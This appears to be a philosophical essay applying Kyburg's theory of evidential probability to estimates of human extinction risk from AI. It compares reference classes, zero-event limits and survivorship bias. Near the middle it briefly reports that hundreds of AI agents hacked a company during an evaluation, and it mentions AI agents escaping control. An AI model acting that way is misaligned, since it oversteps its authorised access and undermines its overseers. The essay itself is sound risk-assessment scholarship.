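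The Jeffreys estimate and the upper limit of Kyburg's interval differ by a factor of about eight or nine, although they come from the same record. The estimate is an average over all possible rates, and the upper limit is the highest rate that the record does not exclude. The estimate always lies inside Kyburg's interval at these acceptance levels, so the two are consistent. But the estimate depends on the prior, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges. A prior that treats all rates as equally probable would give 1/(*n* + 2), nearly twice as much. When there are no cases at all, the Jeffreys formula gives a probability of one half, whereas Kyburg's interval runs from 0 to 1.

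### Choosing the acceptance level

Kyburg's method avoids a prior but requires an acceptance level, and every limit in the table depends on that level. He wanted the stakes to determine it. In his example, Sam and Sally want to bet on some event, and each has a hundred dollars and no change. The longest odds they can agree on are 99 to 1. A probability below 0.01 can't affect how they bet, so Kyburg lets them treat an event that unlikely as practically impossible, which makes 1 per cent a suitable acceptance level for them.

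The stakes also limit how a reasoner can use a statistic she has accepted. Suppose she accepts, at a 1 per cent risk of error, that a coin lands heads between 48 and 52 per cent of the time. The chance of twelve heads in twelve tosses is then at most about 1 in 2,600, which seems to justify offering a thousand to one against it. Kyburg says she should not make the offer, because there may be a 1 per cent chance that she is wrong about the coin, and that is far larger than the probability she is betting on. He holds in general that probabilities smaller than the acceptance level, here 1 per cent, are not significant.

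Under this principle, some of the upper limits in the table are too small to use as probabilities. At the 1 per cent level, the upper limit drops below 0.01 once the record reaches 459 cases, so the limit of 0.005 for 1,000 cases is too small. At the 5 per cent level, the upper limit drops below 0.05 at 59 cases, so the limit of 0.036 for 81 cases is also too small. Both records support treating the outcome as practically impossible in decisions with moderate stakes, but neither supports a bet at long odds.

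A reasoner with more at stake has to choose a stricter level and accept a wider interval. At a level of 1 in 10,000, the upper limits for 9, 81 and 1,000 cases are about 0.64, 0.11 and 0.009. Making the level a hundred times stricter only about doubles the limit in a long record. But as the tolerated risk approaches zero, the interval from any fixed record approaches [0, 1]. Human extinction is about the highest possible stake, so Kyburg's criterion gives no obvious point at which to stop making the level stricter.

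The criterion also qualifies Kyburg's claim that evidence alone fixes a probability. Two people with the same records but different stakes will accept different intervals. He can reply that they would agree if they used the same level, and that the level is stated openly. But a prior can be stated openly too, so the advantage over Bayesian methods is smaller than it appears.

Risks of error also accumulate. In *Probabilistic Acceptance*, a paper from the 1990s, Kyburg (2013) considers a scientist who rejects two hypotheses, each at the 1 per cent level. She should be only 98 per cent confident that she was right both times. She can rely on either conclusion alone at odds of up to about 100 to 1, but on both together only up to about 50 to 1. If *k* statements are each accepted with a risk of error *e*, the combined risk can be as high as *k* times *e*. Combining upper limits from three reference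 classes, each accepted at 1 per cent, therefore carries a risk of up to 3 per cent that at least one limit is wrong.

Accepting many statements because each is probable enough leads to Kyburg's lottery paradox. Suppose a reasoner accepts any statement that has at most a 1 per cent chance of being false. In a fair lottery with a hundred tickets, she accepts that each ticket will lose, although she knows that one will win. Most philosophers responded by restricting what she may accept. Kyburg instead denied that accepting several statements separately commits her to accepting all of them together. She may draw conclusions from any one of them, but a conclusion that needs several must itself be probable enough to accept.

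For this reason Kyburg kept two bodies of knowledge, one for evidence and one with a less strict standard of acceptance for practical decisions. If a 1 per cent risk of error is acceptable for decisions, he suggests accepting evidence only at a risk of about half a per cent, so that two pieces of evidence can be combined without exceeding the limit. An argument that relies on many separate records would need an even lower risk for each.

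*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* describes a way to avoid a fixed threshold. If 90 per cent of the birds in a sample fly, the reasoner records that as a fact about the sample only, and separately records her belief that the sample probably resembles the population. She can then conclude from later evidence that the sample was biased without having to withdraw a statement about all birds.

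### Records that only survivors can keep

The acceptance level allows for a sample that is unrepresentative through bad luck, but not for one that is biased. The physicist Arthur Eddington gave the example of a fishing net with a two-inch mesh. Suppose it brings up 1,000 fish, none shorter than two inches. The zero-event formula gives an upper limit of 0.5 per cent for the share of fish in the sea that are shorter than that, but the net would have brought up the same catch in a sea full of them.

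Kyburg's rules alone don't rule out this mistake. The catch belongs to the class of all sets of 1,000 fish in that sea, and at least 99 per cent of those sets would lead to a correct limit. It also belongs to the narrower class of sets that the net could catch. The frequency of correct limits in that class depends on how many small fish there are, which nobody knows, so its interval is [0, 1]. Because that interval contains [0.99, 1], the two don't conflict, and the strength rule selects the general class. The theory avoids this result only if it includes a default assumption that samples are random, to be dropped as soon as there is evidence of bias.

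Records of human survival may be biased in a similar way. Anyone who counts past inventions that caused human extinction will find none, however dangerous the inventions were, because one such case would have left nobody to count. For the same reason, anyone who counts past prophecies of human extinction will find that they all failed. This problem does not affect counts of other species' extinctions, which humans can record.

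Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, analyse this effect with a simple model. Let *P* be the probability of a catastrophe in some period and *Q* the probability that observers survive it. Among histories that still contain observers at the end, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to about 0.09, so survivors who took their own history as typical would put the risk at less than a fifth of its true value. They could correct the figure if they knew *Q*. But for an event that kills everyone, *Q* is 0 and the share is 0 whatever the value of *P*, so survivors cannot recover *P* from their records.

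Other researchers have looked for evidence that is not filtered by survival. Tegmark and Bostrom's *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005) uses the fact that the Earth formed fairly late compared with other habitable planets. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. The paper concludes that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019) derives limits on the extinction rate from 200,000 years of human survival, then compares them with the extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of known natural hazards. They judged that selection was unlikely to have distorted these limits much, but they offered no similar assurance about dangers that earlier humans did not face. Freitas-Groff suggests that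 selection may favour worlds where natural risks are low compared with those that people create.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record needs a correction for this effect. An example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might take that view. Fifty marksmen in a firing squad all miss their prisoner. He could not have observed his own death, but his survival is still excellent evidence that they meant to miss, because he would almost certainly have died otherwise. Likewise, humanity is more likely to have survived to the present if the risks were low.

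The disagreement is partly about which class of histories to use. Suppose each of nine inventions had a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity. In 511 out of 512 histories nobody would be left, and in the remaining one the survivors would wrongly accept 0.40 as an upper limit. This mistake occurs in less than the tolerated 1 per cent of all histories, but in every history that still contains people. Those who want a correction use only the histories with survivors, so they can infer nothing narrower than [0, 1] from a record of survival.

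This record is more like the firing squad than the fishing net. In a sea full of small fish, the net gives a misleading sample every time, but a dangerous series of inventions would rarely leave anyone to be misled. Defenders of a correction can answer that if the universe contains many inhabited planets, some will have survivors even when the risk is high, and we could only have found ourselves among the survivors. But any particular planet, including ours, is still more likely to have survivors if the risk is low. The argument against a correction therefore seems stronger, although Kyburg's rules add little to it. They would select the class of all histories only because its interval is narrower, and choosing the narrower interval gave the wrong answer about the fish.

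## Can an unprecedented event have a reference class?

A record of past cases bears on AI only if AI is another case of the same kind. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no useful record of such cases exists.

In their view, a government that restricts what people may do, for instance by limiting open releases of AI models, owes them a justification, and an unsupported probability isn't one. A forecaster can defend a probability only by induction from past cases, deduction from a reliable model, or appeal to her own judgement.

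### An event like no other

Induction needs a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that extinction caused by AI has none because it is "an event like no other". They add that this is a matter of degree. No forecast has a single correct class, and past cases become less useful as the process that produced them grows less like the one behind the new case. Coin tosses are at the reliable end of the scale. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20 per cent depending on which past drivers she uses, which is good enough for selling car insurance. Political events are harder. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that one could class a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

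Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much harder to find a reference class for AI extinction than for the Greek case. They mention that people have tried animal extinctions, global transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. They say the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and they think none of the three classes provides evidence on either question.

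Deduction requires a model, and they see no reliable one for technological progress and governance. Astronomers, by contrast, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have observed.

That leaves judgement. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and a quarter of them put it at 12 per cent or higher. The median among the superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1 per cent. She would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, and it would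 take about a hundred million forecasts to detect this under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz also concludes from the spread of forecasts that "we are clueless". The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes her comparison of a 30.5 per cent estimate from nine forecasters with the tournament's 0.38 per cent. This comparison overstates the disagreement, because the higher figure is for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 and the lower one is for extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is fairer, since everyone in it answered the same question.

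In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated that AI risk has no useful reference class. They call a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Early that year, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and later measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative, because further observation is unlikely to settle it. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, as speculative.

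In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated harm. Later that year, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, they revised some of their views on safety. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. *At a glance*, their guide to their own work, lists the 2024 essay among its foundational essays.

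They do use past technologies as a guide to other questions. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan draws on historical analogy to argue that AI will transform the world over decades. A critic's essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attacks the inference that because AI's effects will be gradual, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. But it is consistent to use past technologies to forecast how fast AI will spread while refusing to use them to forecast extinction, because a class can be informative about one target property and nearly useless for another.

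### Kyburg's reply

Kyburg shared this distrust of invented numbers. *Objective Probability* considers whether his friend Sam will be at home after supper. Someone who has known Sam for a long time has a rough idea of how often he goes to the movies on weeknights, even though the case looks too particular for statistics because it depends on whether a good Western is showing and whether Sam has a chemistry examination tomorrow. Kyburg warned against treating the variety of such details as "an excuse for guessing wildly".

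He denied, however, that events divide into repeatable and unique ones. Any event is unique if described fully enough, but it also belongs to some kind. A particular coin toss happens at one time and place, so nobody can repeat it. We call tosses repeatable because they recur in the respects that matter, and we learn from experience which respects those are.

Under the equivalence condition, even a statement about an unusual event has statistics, because the statistics for any statement known to have the same truth value also apply to it. The two statements need not mean the same thing, and neither fact has to cause the other.

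This defeats the claim that AI catastrophe has no reference class. But Kyburg's guarantee is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor's considered claim, which is that AI catastrophe has no useful reference class. A class without a record contributes only the interval from 0 to 1, which gives us no information about how likely a catastrophe is.

Narayanan and Kapoor discount a record according to how little its cases resemble the new one, but Kyburg's rules contain no measure of resemblance. Under his rules, the reasoner uses the record of the broad class until she has conflicting statistics for a narrower one, as with the Mormon applicant for life insurance. So even a striking difference between AI and earlier inventions doesn't change the probability until someone has counted cases that show its effect.

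An insurer can accept that policy because she can eventually check which differences change the death rate. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so the absence of conflicting statistics is poor evidence that AI resembles the other members of a class. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger position on this point, but their alternative includes no way to measure how remote a class must be before its record becomes worthless. In practice, they place AI on the scale by intuition.

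Their category of speculative risk does not affect the reply. YR4 would either hit or miss, just as Alice will either survive the year or die. On Kyburg's approach, an impact can still have a probability between 0 and 1, based on the frequency of errors in measurements like the astronomers'. The interval for a zero-event class also starts at zero, so the risk could be zero.

### Restating the question

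"AI causes human extinction" appears to have the same truth value as certain statements about a species, an invention and a prediction. If the reasoner knows that each of these equivalences holds, the statistics for species, inventions and predictions all apply to the extinction claim. In some versions of these statements, she does not know this.

The species version is that humans go extinct because they met a more capable agent. The word "because" is essential, since an asteroid might kill everyone after advanced AI arrives without AI having caused the extinction. A record that counts every extinction following a meeting with a more capable agent, including those due to a changing climate, therefore has the wrong target property. The species version also covers only catastrophes in which AI has surpassed us, so the equivalence would fail if terrorists used a narrow AI system to design a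 virus that killed everyone. AI would then have helped cause our extinction without being a more capable agent than we are.

The reasoner also does not know that humanity belongs to this class, since an AI of that kind may never exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that between 20 and 60 per cent of species in this position die out as a result. If she knows nothing about whether such an AI will arrive, the probability that it arrives and then causes our extinction ranges from 0 to 0.60. She can keep the lower limit of 0.20 only by adding the AI's arrival to her body of knowledge as a supposition, which makes her result conditional on it.

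She must also count the right unit. In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, Kyburg remarks that almost all species of mammal bear live young, although half of all mammals never give birth. Similarly, the share of species that died out after humans reached them differs from the share of human arrivals that wiped out at least one species. Humanity would be one species facing a newcomer, so only the first share applies.

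With inventions, the equivalence is almost trivial. AI causes human extinction if and only if AI is an invention that causes human extinction. The reasoner also knows that AI belongs to the class of inventions that people have considered dangerous. The difficulties are deciding what counts as one invention and how long to observe it. If each AI system is a separate invention, the catastrophe happens if any one of them causes it. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per system would be about 9.5 per cent over a thousand systems with independent risks. The reasoner must therefore convert a record of single systems in this way before using it to estimate the risk from AI as a whole. Likewise, if the record follows each invention for fifty years, it supports a conclusion only about AI's first fifty years.

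The prediction version relies on a prediction coming true if and only if what it predicts happens. That works for a flat prediction that AI will kill everyone by a stated date, but not for most of the forecasts in the news. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years above 10 per cent. Survival would not prove him wrong, and neither outcome would make such an estimate come true, so it can't join a class of predictions that either succeeded or failed. The date matters too, because if someone predicts extinction by 2030 and it doesn't happen, AI might still cause it in 2040. The reasoner therefore needs a prediction with the same outcome and deadline as the statement whose probability she wants.

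### Too many classes

The prediction version also gives an unprecedented event endless reference classes, unless some restriction is added. Every statement is equivalent to the claim that it is true, so "AI causes human extinction" belongs to the class of statements shorter than six words and to the class of statements printed on a Monday.

Contrived classes can replace an informative interval with [0, 1]. Suppose the reasoner takes it as given that a more capable AI arrives, and knows that between 10 and 30 per cent of species in that position die out as a result (invented figures again). Someone proposes a class of humans and 99 species that humans wiped out. At least 99 of its 100 members have the target property, so its interval is [0.99, 1]. Someone else proposes a class of humans and 99 species that met humans and survived, which has the interval [0, 0.01]. Both classes lie inside the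 original one and conflict with it, so specificity deletes the original record. The two contrived intervals also conflict with each other, which leaves the reasoner with their cover, [0, 1].

Kyburg blocks classes like humans plus 99 extinct species by stipulation. The simple system in *Objective Probability* starts from a finite set of potential reference classes and a finite set of properties. If two classes are included, their overlap must be too, so anyone who admits Canadians and scouts must also admit Canadian scouts. The axioms don't require including the class formed by merging two others. Humans plus 99 extinct species would therefore be included only if someone had put that class on the original list. But Kyburg doesn't explain there how to draw up the list, and a person who already knows the frequencies could choose one that favours the answer she wants.

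Ordinary language offers some guidance in choosing a reference class. James Franklin and Scott Sisson discuss the problem in a 2007 report on extreme risks, which *How Do and How Should Human Beings Use Reference Classes (Relative Frequencies)?* (2007) quotes at length. They imagine Tex, a Texan philosopher, in a world where 90 per cent of Texans and 10 per cent of philosophers are rich. They say there is no useful theory of how to combine the two figures into one probability. Kyburg's cover rule would return the interval from 0.10 to 0.90 rather than a single number. People do better, they argue, because long experience teaches them which classes are relevant. Natural languages already reflect such experience, since their words tend to pick out things that help people predict.

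This gives a reason to prefer "species" and "invention" to an arbitrary list of a hundred animals. It gives much less support to "more capable agent" or "dangerous technology", because people have not spent centuries using those phrases to predict extinctions. Franklin and Sisson conclude that people should rely on intuition for the final assessment of risks, with formal statistics as an aid. A follower of Kyburg could use intuition to choose the vocabulary, but not to adjust the interval afterwards.

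### The outside view

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict from a record of similar cases, and the inside view when they reason from the details of the case at hand. The economist Robin Hanson applied the outside view to AI in 2008. His reference class was past jumps in the rate of economic growth, such as those that came with farming and industry. He thought another jump could make the economy grow enormously faster, but that a single AI project was unlikely to take over the world.

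Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, replied that the outside view works when new cases come from the same source as the old ones. For example, students' past delays are a good guide to when they will finish their next assignment. He thought the causes at work in AI differed too much from those in farming for farming to be a guide to AI. In a 2010 essay, he also complained that people use the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. Someone names a class, then dismisses any argument about the details as special pleading. An opponent can name a different class in return, and the two may go on trading classes with no way to choose between them, which people in these debates call "reference class tennis".

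Freitas-Groff (2023) uses many reference classes at once. Depending on how he interprets and combines them, he gets a prior probability of human extinction from advanced AI by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He argues that the classes offer a case for concern that does not depend on speculation, although most of them do not support a probability of doom above 50%. He treats the results as a starting point that people should then adjust. The choice of classes is still a matter of judgement, however, as are the weights he gives them in his averages, which others can dispute.

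Kyburg's rules don't weight reference classes. If two people propose conflicting classes and no rule deletes either, the answer is an interval that covers both classes' intervals, so neither person can impose their own figure. Classes with no recorded catastrophe are an exception, because their intervals never conflict. The person who proposes the class with the longer record gets the narrower interval, and that interval becomes the answer.

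Yudkowsky's complaint about details is a stronger objection to Kyburg. A detail can override the record of a broad class, as Tweety's being a penguin overrides the record for birds, but only if there are statistics for the narrower class. The reasoner doesn't have to count the cases herself. She may take a statistic from a handbook or a dependable colleague, and a physical theory could also supply one, as in the case of large asteroid impacts. But an argument about how an AI would behave cannot affect the probability until it supports some frequency firmly enough for her to accept it. Most arguments for and against AI catastrophe don't do this, so the method leaves them out, which is a considerable drawback.

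### Admitting a class

Since one badly chosen class can determine the answer or make it useless, each candidate should pass five tests before it enters the calculation. Three of them (equivalence, membership and a matching property) come from Kyburg's definition of probability. The other two are additions, one to guard against contrived lists and the other against biased samples, which his rules don't always exclude.

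1. The reasoner knows that AI catastrophe happens if and only if the member in question has the target property. Hubinger's forecast fails this test.
2. She knows that the member belongs to the class, or states openly that she is supposing it. The species class needs such a supposition.
3. The record counts the same outcome as the statement about AI, with the same kind of cause, unit and period. The Industrial Revolution fails as a precedent for extinction because its record concerns social and economic change. Accidents that killed many people can enter only as accidents that did not kill everyone.
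4. Someone who didn't know the outcomes could decide which cases belong to the class. This excludes the two lists of 99 species.
5. Whoever compiled the record did not select cases by their outcome. A list of famous extinctions fails, because species that survived had no chance of appearing on it.

Incidents in which AI agents escape control could pass all five tests if someone compiled them systematically. They would also answer part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since they are cases of the loss of control for which the two found no record. Kapoor and Narayanan take the 2026 incidents as support for their view that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while the agents are still far from causing serious harm. For the probability of AI catastrophe, however, the target property is killing everyone, which no incident has done. The incidents would therefore form another zero-event class.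 It would give an upper limit on the probability that a single incident kills everyone, and the limit for all future incidents combined would rise with their number.

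## What does the record of dangerous technologies give?

AI is one of many inventions that people have feared, and no invention has ended humanity. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, point out that nobody can establish a relative frequency of human extinction without a past extinction. Kyburg's method can still give an upper limit, because the zero-event formula needs only the number of harmless cases, but it is difficult to decide what to count as a case.

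### Counting inventions

Freitas-Groff used Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions to count threatening inventions in three ways. First, he counted every invention for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. Second, he grouped these inventions into fairly distinct categories, guided by whether one invention had made an earlier one obsolete. Third, he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to work out how many past inventions he would have found threatening.

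He published probabilities rather than counts, but his formulas are simple enough to solve for the counts. For example, his fifty-year estimate for categories is 0.050, which is 1/(2*n* + 2) when *n* is 9. The other counts can be found the same way, and his upper limits match the zero-event formula at an acceptance level of 1 per cent.

| What he counted | Cases followed for 50 years | Upper limit | Cases followed for 10 years | Upper limit |
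|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions, estimated from emerging technologies | about 7 | 0.49 | about 7 | 0.46 |
| Categories of invention | 9 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Single inventions | 81 | 0.055 | 91 | 0.049 |

The ten-year counts are higher, presumably because some of the inventions are less than fifty years old. Freitas-Groff thinks all these limits are clearly too high to be estimates of the risk. He thinks even his much lower Jeffreys estimates may be too high, since they leave out other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

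### Which inventions belong?

Freitas-Groff acknowledges that his definition of a threatening invention is subjective. The class contains no disasters, so leaving them out can't bias it, but adding or removing inventions changes the answer. Adding the crossbow to the list lowers the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe as much as adding the hydrogen bomb does.

One way to shorten the list is to keep only the inventions that resemble past causes of mass death. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. He notes that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe of this size, so being new does not by itself make a technology unusually dangerous. He therefore looks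 for features shared with past causes. Engineered pathogens would be new organisms that copy themselves, like the germs behind epidemics. Nuclear weapons make the worst possible war worse. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt to new data, and they may learn to coordinate and seek power, as groups of humans do.

If the reasoner counts only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as precedents for AI, she has two cases, neither of which has caused the kind of catastrophe feared from AI. Her interval for the probability of catastrophe then runs from 0 to 0.90. She might add recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, because biologists paused some of these experiments in the 1970s for fear of creating new diseases. With three cases the interval runs from 0 to 0.78, which is still too wide to be of much use.

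Warnings made when a technology was invented would be a better criterion than a story constructed today, because a reader could check for them without knowing what happened next. Someone would still have to judge whether the biologists' worry, which was mainly about epidemics, is close enough to a fear of extinction.

### Is one invention one trial?

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The test settled that question almost at once, but the danger of nuclear war began the same year and has continued since, so the two fears can't be counted in the same way.

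Freitas-Groff's method counts nuclear weapons as a single harmless case once fifty years have passed. Very few bombs existed in the first few of those years, so surviving them is weak evidence about the decades that followed. If the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear weapons has instead been constant, the 81 years since 1945 (a number unrelated to the 81 inventions) count as about 1.6 harmless periods of fifty years. Taken alone, they give an upper limit of 0.94 on the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons in the next fifty years.

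The way danger changes over time also affects how much evidence the other inventions provide. If each invention is equally dangerous in every decade, 81 inventions that were harmless for fifty years supply 405 harmless decades, and the ten-year limit falls from 0.049 to 0.011. If nearly all the danger comes in the first decade, they supply only 81, and the limit stays at 0.049. The count of inventions doesn't show which assumption is correct.

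A case counted as harmless may have come close to disaster. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.001 and 7 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. At a constant rate, that is between 0.05 and 97 per cent over fifty years. Nuclear war need not kill everyone, but nuclear weapons count as one harmless case at either end of this range. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes Gordon Woo's proposal to analyse near misses as well, because a historical record is likely to contain too few very rare events. Kyburg's reasoner could use near misses only if she also knew how often they turn into catastrophes.

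The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. The atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile count as three inventions, but a single war could involve all of them. If all the inventions in each category would cause harm in the same event, 81 inventions provide no more evidence than nine categories.

Even with independent inventions, the reasoner has to decide whether AI is a single invention or a category. Freitas-Groff's figures average nine inventions to a category. If each invention has a risk of 0.055, the chance that at least one of nine causes extinction is

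1 − (1 − 0.055)^9 ≈ 0.40,

which is the upper limit for categories. The two limits are the same evidence expressed in different units. The lower one applies to a single AI invention comparable to an entry on his list. AI as a whole, in which new systems keep replacing old ones, looks more like a category, and its limit is 0.40. A reasoner who lists both intervals and lets the strength rule choose the narrower one has mixed up her units.

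### Why the broadest class wins

Suppose the reasoner nevertheless treats AI as a single invention. Her intervals for two, three and 81 dangerous inventions all start at 0, so they do not conflict, and she uses strength to choose the interval from the list of 81, which is [0, 0.055].

She has no reason to stop at 81, because AI also belongs to the class of all inventions, which includes the pencil. A thousand inventions without an extinction give an upper limit of 0.0046. Patent offices have granted millions of patents, and ten million inventions without an extinction would give a limit of about 1 in 2 million. The class "all inventions" defeats "dangerous inventions" because its record is longer.

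This looks wrong because the safety of pencils is no evidence about the safety of bombs. Suppose the thousand inventions consist of the 81 dangerous ones and 919 that could not possibly end humanity. The limit of 0.0046 applies to the average over all thousand. If the other 919 contribute no risk, the average allows a rate among the dangerous inventions of up to

0.0046 × 1,000/81 ≈ 0.057.

This is almost the same as the 0.055 that the reasoner already had. She learned nothing about the bombs from the pencils. She got the lower figure by averaging dangerous inventions with safe ones, and then applied that average to a dangerous one.

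A defender of the strength rule can answer that the reasoner should use the broad class until a count shows that the narrow one differs, as Kyburg did about the Mormon applicant for life insurance. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of magpies. The reasoner knows that between 70 and 80 per cent of birds chirp, but knows only that between 0 and 99 per cent of magpies do, so nothing suggests that magpies differ from other birds. Likewise, no count shows that dangerous inventions end humanity more often than harmless ones such as pencils.

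The defender can add that the narrowest reference classes have hardly any data. A reasoner who keeps narrowing the class will end with advanced AI, which has no record.

Kyburg holds that probabilities below the acceptance level are not significant, which also limits how far harmless cases can lower the estimated risk. At the 1 per cent level, even ten million pencils support nothing more precise than "below 1 per cent". But this protection weakens as the level becomes stricter. At a level of 1 in a million, ten million harmless patents would support an upper limit of about 1.4 in a million.

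The comparison with magpies is weaker than it looks, because people call an invention dangerous when they can see how it might kill, whereas nobody picked out magpies for a feature that might stop them chirping. The two classes of invention also differ in the harm they have done. Atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in 1945, while pencils have caused no comparable harm. Dangerous inventions would therefore have a higher rate of killing 100,000 people, and with enough cases the intervals for the two classes would conflict. Specificity would then select the dangerous class. But Kyburg's rules treat killing 100,000 people and killing everyone as separate target properties, so the difference in the first does not affect the probability of the second.

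A single event could change the result. Suppose one of the 81 dangerous inventions had caused some lesser catastrophe and none of the other 919 had. The reasoner now has grounds for stating a lower limit too, and she divides the 1 per cent risk of error equally between the two limits. The interval for dangerous inventions is about [0.00006, 0.088], and the interval for all thousand is about [0.000005, 0.0074]. Neither lies inside the other, so she deletes the broad class by specificity, and the upper limit rises from about 0.005 to 0.088. Nobody would survive to record an extinction, so the record could not contain the event that would lead her to use the dangerous class for that risk.

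The sensible fix is to exclude a class when the reasoner has good reason to think its extra members carry no risk. Kyburg's three rules do not include this restriction, although she could impose it when she chooses her vocabulary. It removes the pencils, but it could also rule out the list of 81. If a crossbow could never have ended humanity, it should be removed too, and each such removal raises the limit. Cutting the list to the three strongest candidates would raise it from 0.055 to 0.78. She can't use the historical record to decide where to stop cutting, because humanity survived every invention in it.

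### Known extinction hazards

Freitas-Groff considers a related class of threats whose risk of causing extinction has been estimated partly from empirical evidence. It includes asteroids, exploding stars, pandemics, nuclear war and biological attacks. He puts AI in this class because people have argued that it, like these threats, could end humanity. His estimates of the risk over fifty years run from 0 to 0.056 per cent, and the highest is about a hundredth of the limit from the 81 inventions.

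Most of these figures come from models. The highest, for bioterrorism, relies on a power law, in which the frequency of attacks falls by a fixed factor each time the death toll grows tenfold. Freitas-Groff fits the power law to the attacks on record and extends it to an attack that kills eight billion people, which gives a probability of 0.00112 per cent per attack. With an average of one attack a year, that comes to 0.056 per cent over fifty years. For asteroids more than ten kilometres across, he uses a yearly probability of about 1 in 1.5 million.

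Extending a pattern so far beyond the data can give very different results. Steinhardt finds that events killing 1 per cent of humanity have occurred at a rate of about 0.02 a year, and that the rate is roughly inversely proportional to the death toll. If that pattern held up to the death of everyone, the rate would be 0.0002 a year, or a chance of about 1 per cent over fifty years. This figure covers wars, famines and epidemics together, so it should be higher than a figure for bioterrorism alone, but it is about eighteen times the highest estimate in Freitas-Groff's class.

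Disagreements can be much larger even about a single hazard. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of such hazards. Two came from analyses of experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. Both analyses multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues also quote a researcher's conclusion that the probability of a severe solar storm is "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

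The reasoner should not accept 0.056 per cent as an upper limit for this class. Kyburg requires her to be nearly certain of a statistic before she uses it, and a model that can produce such different answers doesn't justify that confidence. If she did accept the limit, she would prefer it on grounds of strength to the limits from 81 or even a thousand inventions. But it is far below a 1 per cent acceptance level, so she could not use it as a probability at that level even if the model were sound.

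The class also may not represent AI fairly. Freitas-Groff expects its figures to be too low because an AI could pursue a goal, which makes killing everyone more likely than it would be in an accident. He adds that they might be too high because researchers have examined the hazards in the class more thoroughly than they have examined AI.

### AI systems so far

Existing AI systems resemble future AI more closely than bombs or asteroids do, but none has come close to causing extinction. In 2023 Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen recorded incidents in which AI systems killed people, and he thought the reasonable count was below ten. He fitted several statistical distributions to the numbers of victims and extended them to eight billion deaths, which gave yearly probabilities from 0 to about 1 in 10,000. None of the distributions passed a goodness-of-fit test, and he considered the exercise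 uninformative about extinction.

The choice of unit causes trouble here too. Freitas-Groff tried AI companies, major AI companies, patents and journal articles as the unit. About 0.03 per cent of AI companies founded since 1982 had a critical incident, compared with 11 per cent of major AI companies. Critical incidents include serious disruption at a national scale. For extinction, all four are zero-event classes. There are far more articles than companies, so the strength rule would use journal articles as the reference class for the risk of extinction from AI.

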